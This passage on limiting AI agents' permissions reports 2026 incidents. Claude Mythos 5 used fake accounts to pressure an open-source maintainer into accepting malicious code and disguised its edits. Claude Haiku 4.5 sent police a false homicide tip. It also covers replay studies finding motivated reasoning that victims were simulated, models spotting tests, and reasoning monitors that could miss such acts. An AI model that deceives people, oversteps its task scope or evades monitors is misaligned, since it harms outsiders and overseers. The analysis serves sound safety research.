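Acting through people is treated as a type of environment, called "mediated", rather than as one of these levels. Mediated environments rank below physical ones and above simulated ones. A financial adviser that can only recommend trades is in a mediated environment, but if its client accepts 99 recommendations out of 100, it has nearly as much control over the client's money as a program that trades directly.

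Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that empowerment could measure the degree of impact, with scores from 0 to 1 and cut-offs at 0.33 and 0.67. This measure has the same problem here as in the note-taker example. An agent scores high if an approver writes a different reply to each of its messages, even if every reply is a refusal.

On another scale, for autonomy, an agent that does most things alone but needs a person's input for critical decisions is at level 3 of 5. An agent that must ask for confirmation might well get this rating. It would get the same rating whether it gave the person accurate information or lied to them, because the scale measures how much the agent depends on the person's input, not what that input is based on.

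An agent on the live internet doesn't fit neatly into any of the three environments. Its environment isn't mediated, because it can open an account or post a comment without anyone's help, but it doesn't handle physical objects. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call their ratings initial guidance that may need adjusting. They also note that the same model can have a very different profile depending on its tools and surroundings, which is a good reason to control the tools.

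### An attempt on a real software project

In July 2026, an AI agent tried to get a stranger to approve something harmful. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was running a cybersecurity challenge in which agents tried to find a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. AISI had given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

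In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. Outsiders can propose changes to such projects, but a maintainer has to accept them, so a proposal works much like a confirmation request. Mythos 5 created several fake accounts and used them to pressure the maintainer. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* that it told the maintainer, "I don't think your warning is fair."

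The maintainer refused the code, and UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. The institute doesn't treat this as proof that its safeguards worked. It says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

This is close to the publishing example, except that the first route was closed. Mythos 5 couldn't change the project itself, so it tried to deceive the person who could. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone, though the institute hadn't told it not to. In some runs, a mistake in the setup led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution. But UK AISI says the mistake doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because the agent sometimes acted the same way when it had everything it needed.

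Mythos 5 also stayed inside its *sandbox*, the sealed environment that kept it away from the institute's other systems. It reached the maintainer through internet access that the institute had given it for downloading tools. That permission also allowed the agent to write to strangers.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) finds that nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs included unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. It adds that the test ran without the cyber safeguards used on Anthropic's generally released models. Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

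### When an agent decides that a person isn't real

Mythos 5 had called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. To find out how much this mattered, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident with a simulator supplying the results of the model's actions, so nothing reached the real internet. Agents on long tasks periodically summarise their work and continue from the summary. The researchers took a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

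With about four pieces of evidence added, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when it went on with the task instead, it continued the attack in every sample, even with sixteen pieces of evidence. When the summary also had a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. (An operator would normally put such a rule in the agent's instructions, where it might carry more weight.)

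Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers use such assistants too. All the clearly invalid reasons that Järviniemi and colleagues identified supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which let the model continue with its plan. They call this a form of motivated reasoning but acknowledge that their evidence about its causes is indirect.

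This is a problem for any rule that relies on the agent to recognise people. A rule against manipulating people gives the maintainer little protection if the agent can persuade itself that the maintainer isn't a person.

Other models behaved the same way as Mythos 5. Six of the seven models in the replays frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The result depends somewhat on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their behaviour.

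Another test used 100 simulated scenarios to measure how often models would attack an outsider during a cybersecurity challenge. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code and, when it didn't, the main reason stated in its reasoning.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
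| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver an attack, but mostly because obstacles prevented it. It might behave worse in an environment with fewer obstacles.

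The figures for the newer models are hard to interpret. GPT-6 Astra concluded in 89% of its runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so it may act differently on the real internet. The newer Claude models suspected much more often than Mythos 5 did that the task was a test of their alignment, so their lower rates could reflect either better training or better recognition of tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about which explanation is correct.

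### A false tip to the police

Another incident that July shows how a list of forbidden acts can miss an effect on people. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model, was asked to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July the model submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia.

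According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near a street named on the page. The page didn't contain a description. The model's instructions barred it from logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving personal details or making destructive submissions, but not from filling in a form.

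The police said the tip was flagged as spam and never reached investigators. They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the submission of a sensitive form as one of four kinds of unintended action and calls the real-world impact of the cases minimal.

Unlike Mythos 5, Haiku doesn't seem to have needed anything from the person who would read its message. It was filling in a form because the page suggested that sort of task. The software adds a tip to a database as a few lines of text, much as it would a comment on a recipe. But a detective might have believed the tip and spent a day looking for a man who didn't exist.

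### What permissions can still do

Permissions may still be useful despite these incidents. In both, the agent had broad access to the live internet, and the institute's main remedy is to narrow that access. It is building finer network controls into its cybersecurity tests and adding monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen. Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked.

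The simulated scenarios give some direct evidence that barriers help. In a run where Mythos 5 didn't deliver an attack, Järviniemi and colleagues found it reasoning that it couldn't get an email account or sign up for the site that hosted the project. Written warnings didn't always stop an agent, but a missing account does so whether or not the agent believes the maintainer is real.

Permissions are also easier to check than motives. An inspector can read the list of tools, trace what each one can reach, and confirm that an agent has no path to the payroll system. It is much harder to confirm that the agent would never lie to the payroll manager. Monitors that read an agent's reasoning don't fully solve this, because the reasoning may be wrong in a way that makes the action look acceptable. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of a similar incident, in which one of the company's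 monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour for this reason.

Limiting a person's permissions also limits the damage an agent can do by deceiving them. If the approver can publish only one client's files, an agent that deceives them can expose only that client's files. The agent can do no more through the approver than the approver is permitted to do or can get others to do. An operator can therefore limit the agent further by restricting the approver, for instance by requiring a second person to agree before anything containing salaries goes out.

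The operator can narrow the remaining routes by limiting messages, recipients and identity:

- The agent writes from one account that identifies it as an AI system and names the company running it. It can't pretend to be several enthusiastic strangers, and an approver who catches it in a lie will recognise it next time.
- It can write only to the people its task involves. This protects outsiders such as the maintainer, but not colleagues, and Anthropic lists steering a human coworker among the ways a model may act against its user's instructions.
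- It fills in a form instead of writing freely. If the form has a field for legal clearance, and the software fills in that field from the legal department's own records, the agent can't use it to tell the lie.

The form comes closest to separating the true reason from the lie, because the software checks the claim before the approver sees it. But the software can check only facts that somebody has recorded and included in the form. If the client needs the file tonight because a lease runs out at midnight, and the form has no field for that, the agent can't give the approver the true reason. A free-text box would let the agent explain the lease, but would also let it falsely claim that the legal department had approved an exception.
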